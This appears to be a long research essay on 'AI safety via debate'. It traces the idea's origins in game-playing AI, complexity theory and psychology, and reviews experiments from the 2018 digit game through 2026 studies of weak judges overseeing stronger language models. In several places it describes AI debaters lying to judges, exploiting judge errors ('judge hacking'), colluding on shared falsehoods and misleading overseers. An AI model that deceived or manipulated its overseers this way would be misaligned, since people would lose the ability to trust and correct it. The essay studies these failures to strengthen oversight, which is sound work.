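Whether debate works therefore depends on what persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this is an empirical question and that the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others.

*AI safety via debate* illustrates the idea with a game that OpenAI's researchers played informally. Two players can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't, and one player has to persuade the judge that it shows a dog. The honest player marks a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The liar can't admit this, so he says that it is a blade of grass. The honest player then points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep adding lies to support the earlier ones, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which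 the honest player may reveal. According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement, which has the same title as the paper, the honest player tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, and moral questions may lack the definite answers that questions about a photograph have. The paper's one formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge.

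If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues also hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium. They hope that self-play, or something like it, will get close to an equilibrium and remain stable there. They also hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so that developers give up little capability by using debate.

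The first hope requires more than the equilibrium guarantee in Go. Debate is zero-sum, so that guarantee holds whatever the judge is like. If the judge always preferred the longer statement, the game would still have an equilibrium, in which both debaters would be extremely wordy. An equilibrium strategy protects a debater from losing, but it protects the person asking the question only if the truth wins. The second hope is that the equilibrium can be learned, as was assumed for Go, in a much larger game. OpenAI acknowledged that self-play had worked well in practice but came with no theoretical guarantees.

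### What a perfect judge could supervise

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that always gives the same verdict on the same debate. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square. The debaters can have unlimited computing power. The table shows which problems H can then supervise. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

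| Statements | What H decides | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Copying correct answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A game of two moves |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | A game of n moves |
| Polynomially many | The same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

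In the first row, H answers the question q unaided, so it can handle only problems that are easy to solve. In the second, a system offers a solution x and H checks it. A large sudoku puzzle fits the second row because filling in the grid can take a long time but checking a completed one is quick.

The third row adds a critic. The holiday question has this form, because the best destination is an x such that, for every alternative y, x is at least as good as y. H could not go through every alternative, but a perfect critic will name a better destination if one exists, so H only has to compare two places. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

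PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long because theorists already knew that every such problem can be written in the form shown in that row.

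Short debates can settle such long computations because each round halves the part in dispute. For example, a program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps without repeating a memory state. To defend a claim about how it ends, the proposer states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, the proposer's account of at least one half must be wrong, and the critic picks that half. The proposer then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds, they are arguing over a single step, which H can check.

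Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 64. The correct answer is 18, but the proposer says 19. The proposer must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split | Half the critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
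| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

The proposer is now committed to 63 being prime. The judge finds that 63 is 7 × 9, and the critic wins. The judge did six additions and tested one number in the whole debate. If the proposer had said 18 and split every range correctly, the critic would have found nothing to attack.

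Doubling the range in which primes are counted adds only one round to the debate. A debate about the number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes 200 rounds, while the best direct counting method Irving and colleagues knew of takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) still uses a counting method with roughly that running time.

The theorem shows how far debate can extend a judge's limited ability, but it is weak evidence that debate will work with people. In the prime example, both debaters have to know the true counts, so they do the hard work instead of the judge. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest proposer may be able to hide an error where no practical critic would find it. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem and assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and conclude from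 it that, in principle, only the debaters' abilities and the available training methods, not the supervision, need limit the system.

Complexity theorists had studied such games before anyone suggested using them for AI safety. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, if the candidates use the right format, the voter can tell who won, with high probability, by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate.

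*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a judge who uses no randomness. The proposer writes out an entire computation, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the question's length, and the paper estimates it at about 20 for a million-bit question. The result still assumes unlimited debaters. Other theorists have been working on more practical rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best protocol covered all problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

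### What debate took from games

Irving and colleagues acknowledge borrowing from game-playing programs, including the natural curriculum that self-play provides and the use of a single network for both sides, which keeps the sides equally strong. Equal strength matters more in debate than in Go, since a proposer much stronger than its critic might tell lies that the critic can't refute.

Even when debaters are equally strong, speaking first or last can give one of them an advantage. Go compensates the second player with extra points, called komi, which the paper puts at 6.5. Komi would work in debate only if judges could give graded scores, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for them. Judges could instead compare two debates, with the speaking order reversed in the second, but they would have to read twice as much. Both debaters could also speak at the same time, but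 this would make the game noisier and perhaps harder to learn.

Go players who are losing start large, risky fights, because losing by fifty points is no worse than losing by one. This raised another worry, that a debater who expects to lose might gamble on a misleading argument. Graded scores could discourage this by penalizing gambles that lower the debater's average score.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he liked having two players, opposed payoffs and no hidden information because machine learning handles such games best. Poker and games for many players need more complicated algorithms, which work less well. A computer can also find an equilibrium in polynomial time for any two-player zero-sum game small enough to write out as a table of payoffs, but nobody knows how to do this for games in general.

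Hidden thoughts complicate this somewhat, because each debater may know things that the other cannot see. Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the numbers its network computed. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute before a judge. Irving later said that debaters would need better tools for interpreting networks before they could show a judge what an opponent was thinking. He wanted such tools partly because a debater trained to win might develop goals of its own, which is called the inner alignment problem and also affects amplification.

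Training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge in a section heading. They make debate zero-sum rather than rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the reward would have to depend on whether the debaters seem honest. Two debaters could then both be rewarded for agreeing on the same plausible falsehood, and neither would gain by exposing the other. In a zero-sum game, a debater wins by exposing the lie. Payoffs must also stay opposed across a series of debates, since players might otherwise trade favours over time. Opposed payoffs therefore matter more in debate, where they give the critic a reason to report what the judge has missed, than in Go, where they mainly make search and training simpler.

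### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they consider the two roughly equivalent. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, also introduced debate as a close relative of iterated amplification in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. One sign of the connection is that the complexity class PSPACE has two standard descriptions, as the problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle and as the problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Debate matches the first description and amplification the second, and the roles in the two methods also correspond.

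| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers | An answerer, which learns from the amplified answers | The proposer, which learns to win |
| Choosing what to examine | A questioner, which imitates the subquestions people ask | The critic, which learns to win |
| Reaching a conclusion | A checker, which imitates how people combine subanswers | The judge, or a model of the judge |

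A debate can follow one path through an amplification tree. If every question splits into three and there are five levels of splitting, the answer depends on 243 questions at the bottom. The critic picks the subanswer most likely to be false, does the same at each level below, and reaches the bottom in five steps. If strong critics never find a false subanswer, that is good evidence that the whole tree is correct.

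The important difference between debate and amplification is who chooses the questions. Irving described a group assessing a job applicant. No one in the group wants to be racist, and no one has considered that they might be. They could break the decision into many sensible subquestions without ever asking whether the applicant's name was affecting their answers. In a debate, a critic would raise the issue if they expected to win by doing so. Amplification can have the same benefit if its questioner is trained adversarially to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's replies, instead of being trained to imitate people. The questions could then be better than any a person would think of.

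An adversarial questioner also makes the tree shallower. Choosing the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing pairs takes about ten levels of amplification. In debate, the proposer names one destination and the critic names a better one if it exists. This works only if the critic is strong enough to find the better destination, so the black-swan problem arises again.

Debate still differs from amplification in that debaters learn from the verdict on a whole debate, while the modules in amplification learn from each step. Christiano and colleagues thought the largest conceptual difference was in who answers a subquestion. Amplification gives it to an independent copy of the model, while in debate it goes to a debater already committed to an answer. That debater has a motive to slant its reply, which an independent copy lacks, and debate relies on the opponent to point out the slant.

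### The failures its authors expected

More than a fifth of the 2018 paper is about what might go wrong. Much of this concerns the judge, who may be biased or unable to follow the argument. Researchers could easily detect one symptom by asking for the judge's opinion throughout the debate. If it still swings with every statement at the end, the debate has not settled anything.

Other questions suit the format badly. The halving method works for a simulation only if each step is fully determined. When the steps involve chance, a dishonest proposer can choose random events that are each plausible but together produce a wildly improbable outcome. Even simple averages are awkward. To defend a figure for the average height of everyone in the world, a proposer would have to give averages for each half of the population, then each quarter, and so on down to one person. Irving said it would be "super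 embarrassing" if an elaborate alignment scheme could not quickly answer a trivial statistical question. His remedy for this case was to pick a person at random and penalise the proposer by the square of the difference between the proposed average and that person's height, so that the true average has the lowest expected penalty. He had no settled answer for vaguer judgments, such as a forecaster's sense that it will rain tomorrow.

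Training might also go round in circles, as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors. Both debaters could learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to catch lies once there are none left to catch. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues suggest practising against a pool of opponents from earlier in training, though they note that this isn't guaranteed to work. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions managed without one.

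The last problem would remain even if training were stable. No practical system reaches an exact equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues could only hope that debaters near one would still try to be honest, missing some arguments but not misleading anyone on purpose. A win rate close to equilibrium does not ensure this. If a debater wins half its debates when honest, but lies in one debate in a hundred and always loses when it lies, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. A Go program with that record would be nearly perfect, but for a system that people consult about important decisions, it would matter a great deal which questions it lied about.

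## Who carried the ideas across, and what else did they draw on?

Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind each ran a large game-playing project alongside research on AI safety. Author lists and interviews suggest that few people worked on both. Debate's inventors had not built game programs, but they followed that work from close by and also drew on complexity theory, philosophy and psychology.

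| Laboratory | Games | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dota 2, from a one-on-one bot (2017) to a team of five that beat the world champions (April 2019) | Learning from human preferences (2017, with DeepMind), debate (May 2018), amplification experiments (October 2018) |
| DeepMind | AlphaGo (2016), AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017), AlphaStar (2019) | Learning from human preferences (2017, with OpenAI), an agenda for reward modelling (2018) |

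### Games and safety in the same laboratories

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base while seeing only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's program learned the game by self-play. The program began training on 30 June 2018, almost two months after the debate proposal appeared, so its victory over the world champions could not have inspired debate. Irving and colleagues did list Dota 2 among the successes of self-play, but they cited a 2017 post about the earlier bot.

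Irving, Christiano and Amodei are not among the Dota paper's 25 authors. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges one of them, Catherine Olsson, but for conversations about belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. She is also not on a list of the Dota team published in December 2018, so she may have joined the project after the debate paper came out.

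*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) provides the clearest link between the Dota project and Amodei, who co-wrote the debate paper. It studies how much data a system can usefully process before each update. The Dota team took the measurements for its own agents, which could use batches of more than a million time steps, while image classifiers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of images. Amodei was therefore working with the team in the year of the debate paper, but on training efficiency, not supervision.

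Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy, provides a firmer connection. OpenAI Five learned using PPO, and John Schulman, first author of the paper that introduced it, gave detailed comments on the debate paper. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's authors, says in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that researchers developed PPO on Atari games and other simulated tasks, and that developers now use it to train language models on human preferences.

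Antonoglou credits DeepMind's interest in games to two of its founders: Demis Hassabis, who had worked in the games industry, and Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was about machines that could learn any task. Legg also worked on safety. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, with Christiano, Amodei and others, and DeepMind's reward-modelling agenda. Beth Barnes was his research assistant, according to AXRP, before she moved to OpenAI, where Irving hired her to run debate experiments with people. Legg was well placed to connect the two kinds of work at DeepMind, but author lists can't show whether he carried any particular technique across.

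### The people behind debate

LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists no game-playing projects. Irving earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, worked on computational physics and geometry at companies including Pixar, and co-led a Google Brain project that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He then led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Irving's own account is the best evidence that game-playing AI influenced debate. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that AlphaGo was "one of the reasons I thought of debate", along with amplification and many conversations with Christiano. AlphaGo suggested a zero-sum game, and it also eased his worry that splitting every question into pieces would make amplification too slow to compete with unsafe methods. AlphaGo ran an explicit tree search during training, which he thought was very important for making the training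 work. His description fits AlphaGo Zero better than the program that beat Lee Sedol, so the influence probably dates from October 2017 or later. The debate paper also credits discussions at a January 2018 retreat organised by the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Christiano came from theoretical computer science. In an interview with AXRP, he said he prefers to start with a concrete problem and try to write an algorithm for it, and to study broad concepts only when the problem requires them. Neither he nor Irving says in his interviews who contributed debate's complexity theory. Christiano's background makes him a plausible source, but Irving is a computer scientist too. The debate paper includes an example in which two systems argue over a flawed lemma in a proof thousands of pages long. This may reflect Irving's earlier work on theorem proving, but no source links the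 two.

Irving and Amodei, who co-wrote the proposal, disagreed about how much supervision advanced AI would need. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled arguing with Amodei about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a "phase shift" beyond human ability, where no existing training data would show how the model would behave.

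Some of the people connected with the 2018 paper were still working on debate eight years later. Rohin Shah and Harri Edwards, who had both commented on it, co-wrote *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which a model learned to debate by reinforcement learning. Jonah Brown-Cohen, another co-author, had earlier written a paper with Irving on the theory of debate, which is listed in ML Anthology's *Irving, Geoffrey*. The idea had also broadened since 2018. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving described debate in its most general sense as "having models that are critiquing themselves", which doesn't require two players or a winner.

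Techniques moved between fields again in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, in which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train one language model to attack another. They generate training data with a running average of each model's recent versions, a technique from co-author Rémi Munos's 2024 work on learning from preferences.

### Sources outside game AI

Irving and colleagues cite only a textbook for their main theorem, but the mathematics behind it is much older than AlphaGo. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published a theory of alternation, which describes computations that switch between steps where at least one choice must succeed and steps where every choice must succeed. They showed that polynomial-time computations of this kind solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

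Another precedent is interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier who can ask random questions can check any problem in PSPACE with just one prover, so in theory no opponent is needed. But his method translates the problem into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a question about ethics or where to go on holiday, whereas a critic can object to a bad answer in ordinary language.

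The aim came from philosophy. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to capture what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for a very long time, considering every counterargument and removing any inconsistencies. He connected this with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for a state in which someone's principles and particular judgments fit together, and with coherent extrapolated volition, a similar idea from the early AI alignment literature. No one can think for that long, so he looked for a definition that divided the thinking into parts and could also serve as a training algorithm. He saw amplification as the first such definition and debate as a variant of it.

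Courts had a smaller role. They may have helped Irving and colleagues explain debate, but there is little evidence that they helped them design it. Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They also point out that lawyers, unlike debaters, can't choose which side to argue for. They suggest studying when legal arguments reach the truth, but they cite no legal scholarship, and their source on competitive debating is an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*.

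Psychology had more influence on the details. The paper cites seven works on belief bias and related errors, and takes several possible remedies from them, such as choosing judges who reason well, changing their instructions and giving them more time, though the evidence on time pressure was mixed. The paper also cites generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, as a case where competition had improved training outside games.

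### An algorithm, a guarantee and an analogy

Alignment researchers have reused game-playing algorithms, cited mathematical guarantees about them and argued by analogy with them. The 2018 debate experiment is a clear example of reusing an algorithm. Two debaters see a handwritten digit, which one names truthfully and the other falsely. They take turns revealing six of its bright pixels to a judge that sees nothing else. The judge is an image classifier that correctly identifies 59.4% of digits from six random pixels.

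Irving and colleagues chose the debaters' moves with Monte Carlo tree search, using AlphaGo Zero's rule for deciding which move to explore next. They ran 10,000 simulations per move but trained no network to guide the search, so every pixel had the same prior probability. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge.

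The search needed little adaptation because there were few legal moves and a program could consult the judge thousands of times per move. The result is evidence that honesty does well in this game when both sides play strongly. It doesn't show whether self-play would teach honesty, since the debaters did no learning. The rules also affected which lies worked. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the honest player could reveal only bright pixels and so could not show a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

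Guarantees are harder to carry across. Irving cited the theorem that computers can solve two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the game. But if debaters had only 1,000 possible statements at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ different debates. The theorem gives no feasible way to solve a game that large, so the case for debate has to rest on how well training works in practice.

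Small changes can also make the theorem no longer apply to a game. Kenton and colleagues give the proposer the fraction of the judge's votes it wins and give the critic the rest. If six votes out of eight favour the proposer, the payoffs are 0.75 and 0.25. This makes the game constant-sum, which preserves the guarantee. But the researchers also penalise critiques and rebuttals that exceed a word limit, and replace a player's reward with −1 if its hidden reasoning is in the wrong format. These penalties have practical uses, but the opponent doesn't gain what the penalised player loses. When they apply, the payoffs are no longer exactly opposed, so the guarantee covers only the division of votes.

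When an interviewer asked Irving whether training systems to say what is good differs from training them to do it, he drew an analogy with Go. Each game is a contest, he replied, but Go players as a whole are working together to discover the best moves. Debaters could likewise compete with each other while the process as a whole finds the best answers. However, the best move in Go is by definition the one most likely to win, whereas the best answer in a debate wins only if the judge recognises it. The analogy therefore assumes what debate's supporters need to establish, and Irving acknowledged that there were "huge questions" about whether the system would work.

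### What comes with a favourite test case

AI researchers have long called chess the drosophila of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in much of their early work. In 2012, the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that the choice of the fruit fly had shaped genetics and that the choice of chess had unintended consequences for AI, particularly in the 1970s, when the game influenced which problems and methods researchers pursued.

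Christiano hoped AlphaGo Zero could be a test case for alignment. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he wrote that researchers could build a candidate solution directly into the program and see immediately what worked. If powerful AI systems turned out "by good fortune" to look like AlphaGo Zero, this might solve much of the problem of aligning them. The leading systems turned out to be language models instead. By 2019 OpenAI's debate researchers were already using standard language-model methods, and Irving thought AlphaGo Zero's style of search might be needed later but wasn't confident.

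Game-playing AI also influenced which form of debate seemed practical. Irving and colleagues considered having a new pair of debaters at each step, with the judge scoring each pair separately. A debater at step seven would then have no reason to defend a lie told at step two, and they thought this might be stronger than the two-player version. But people would have to judge statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than judging the whole, and algorithms for games with many players had been less successful. The record of those algorithms was a sensible reason to start with two players, though it doesn't show which format best brings out the truth.

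The habit of testing methods on problems where someone knows the right answer has lasted longest. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues could not easily test debaters that were cleverer than their judge. They proposed giving debaters information that the judge lacked instead. Knowing more is a different advantage from thinking better, and Kenton and colleagues, reviewing later work, report more mixed results when debaters had no extra information. In their own experiment, they used mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers only to measure the results, not in debate training, though they expect debate to be most useful for tasks where no such answers exist.

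Irving recognised this difficulty for moral questions, since a test needs some source of truth. He suggested asking about two résumés that are identical except that one name sounds white and the other black. People can tell that the verdicts should match without knowing how good the candidate is, so a debater who could use the name to turn a judge against one résumé would expose a failure. He also suggested finding two experts who agree on an answer and tossing a coin to decide which of them must argue against it. Both tests rely on judgments that people already share, so they leave out the disputed questions, where a system would have the most to learn about people's values.

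## Can a fallible judge replace the rules of a game?

A Go player can't change the result of a lost game by arguing, but a debater may be able to persuade a judge to give the wrong verdict, and a system trained to win will learn to do so if it works. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. How well debate works without exact scoring depends on how often the debater arguing for the truth wins before a judge who makes mistakes, which researchers can measure on questions whose answers they already know. The simplest tests leave out reinforcement learning and use either search programs or language models instructed to debate, so unstable training can't explain a poor result.

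### Judging a digit from a few pixels

In the 2018 digit game, an honest player and a liar use tree search to choose which pixels an image classifier sees. The classifier is the judge, and its weakness is easy to measure. Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran the game with six pixels and a harder version with four. They froze the classifiers before the games began. Training the judge during the games would have required the true labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

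| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column gives the judge's accuracy with random pixels, and the other two give the honest player's win rate. In the middle column, the judge picks from all ten digits, as in the first, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The first two columns are therefore the fairest comparison, with a gain of 11.5 points for four pixels and 15 for six. In the last column, the liar names a false digit before the first move, and the judge compares only its scores for that digit and the true one.

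Commitment matters because a liar who hasn't committed to a digit can adapt. If the honest player's first pixels make a 3 look unlikely, the liar can steer towards an 8. A committed liar has to keep defending the same digit, so the honest player can choose pixels that count against it. Irving and colleagues also scored the game in the committed liar's favour. They played it for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine fooled the judge.

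Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first. When the liar had to commit, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%.

The experiment has no condition in which one player chooses all the pixels. Without that comparison, it can't show how much of the gain comes from having an opponent.

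### One player or two

A 2026 redesign of the experiment added the missing condition, consultancy, in which a single system tries to convince the judge and no opponent replies. The redesign divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so the players could compute their exact minimax moves against a frozen judge instead of estimating them by tree search.

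The consultant names a class, such as "8", and reveals the four cells that most raise the judge's score for it. In debate, the proposer names a class and reveals two cells, and the critic reveals the other two to lower the score. The consultant and the proposer each name whichever class they can make score best, with no instruction to be right, so the main measure was how often that class was the true one. The images were digits, clothes and small photographs, each type in its original version and in one that removed the simplest statistical differences between classes.

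The researchers also varied the players' strength. A weaker player picks at random from a longer list of its best moves, and the weakest picks cells at random. The weakest consultant therefore names the class with the highest average score over all possible selections, which makes it equivalent to an ensemble of copies of the judge, each shown different cells.

Stronger consultants named the true class less often against a frozen judge on all six image sets. Their accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the original digits and by 22.8 on the altered ones. Debate's accuracy changed little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But with proposer and critic equally strong, it never beat the ensemble by more than 2.9 points, and on four of the six sets its best margin was less than one point.

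These results suggest that the critic mostly prevents damage. A judge trained on random cells will badly misread a few unusual combinations, and a consultant that searches all 58,905 will find them. A proposer who controls only two cells has to choose a pair that holds up against all 561 pairs the critic could add, and few of the misread combinations survive that test. According to the redesign paper, the critic acts mainly as a regulariser, meaning that it limits judge hacking.

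According to the complexity argument for debate, a critic lets a limited judge settle questions it could not settle with one adviser. The argument assumes a judge whose only limitation is computing power and who knows that opponents chose the evidence. To get closer to such a judge, the researchers trained judges on the games themselves. If the complexity argument explained debate's advantage, the advantage should have survived this training, but it disappeared. When the judge could see which digit the player had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on the original digits and the best version of debate reached 94.1%. Hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference. The trained judge made few errors that a player could exploit, so the critic had little to prevent.

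This is only weak evidence against the complexity argument, because the game may be a poor test of it. Random cells usually point to the right digit, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a question about its plot. The theorem also concerns a judge who lacks computing power, for whom the debaters could do some of the computation, while a judge who sees four cells lacks information. The redesign's judges also learned from true labels, which nobody would have for a disputed question. Still, the results make it harder to cite the 2018 experiment as support for the theory, since reducing judge hacking could have produced the same numbers.

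The redesign also exposed a problem with letting both debaters give the same answer, which the original rules of debate allow. If the critic has to name a digit early and the proposer's digit is clearly the best choice, the critic does best by naming the same one. The payoff is then zero whatever happens, so neither debater has a reason to reveal anything useful. In one set of games, the proposer named the right digit about 94% of the time in two-turn debates, yet a judge who saw only the revealed cells was right 58% of the time, slightly less often than when the cells were random. Having the critic name its digit last restored the incentive to reveal useful cells.

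### Debates in words

The first experiments with written debates used human judges. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had members of New York University's debate team argue about long stories that the debaters could quote from but the judges could not read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported similar results with language models in 2024, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael cautioned that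 Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone.

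Two features of these studies made debate look better than it might be in practice. Because the judge couldn't read the stories, a debater could help just by finding the right quotation. Consultancy did worse partly because the experimenters usually assigned the consultant an answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time.

### When does a critic help?

Research in 2026 has concentrated on where debate stops working. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) studied debates without a fixed form in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages that earlier studies had given debate. Their judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no debater has to defend an answer it rates as wrong. A strong model proposes a solution, a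 second copy agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The same researchers added mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. Accuracy can make a judge that approves everything look better than it is. In one of the logic tests, 60.8% of the answers were right, so such a judge would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

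| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
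| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The column with the proposer's defence shows consultancy. Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains for debate over consultancy: both logic tests, the stronger Qwen pair on code, and the first two pairs on mathematics. On logic and code the gains are large, and debate also beats showing the judge the answer alone. The mathematics results are less clear. Hearing the proposer defend its answer made every judge worse, and for gpt-oss the critic only brought the judge back to where it would have been with no arguments. This resembles the digit game, where the critic mainly undid harm done by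 a one-sided adviser.

In the tests of code and logic, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct answers as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a correct one only wastes an example.

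Elasky and colleagues attribute success to two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that did not improve. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. With only five pairings, the researchers could not separate the effects of the two conditions or rule out that stronger models simply do better.

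Their later figures also cast some doubt on how much the successful judges were checking. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop probably comes from question difficulty, since critics tend to get harder questions wrong. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accepted the critic's claims without checking them. Such a judge is useful while its critic is accurate and honest, but offers little protection against a critic that wants to mislead it.

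In the successful code and logic pairings, the rebuttals added almost nothing. Judges who read only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. In the theory of debate, each extra turn lets the judge settle a harder class of problem, so this result is another sign that the measured gains have a simpler cause. However, the debaters had no training in rebuttal, and later turns may become more useful with it.

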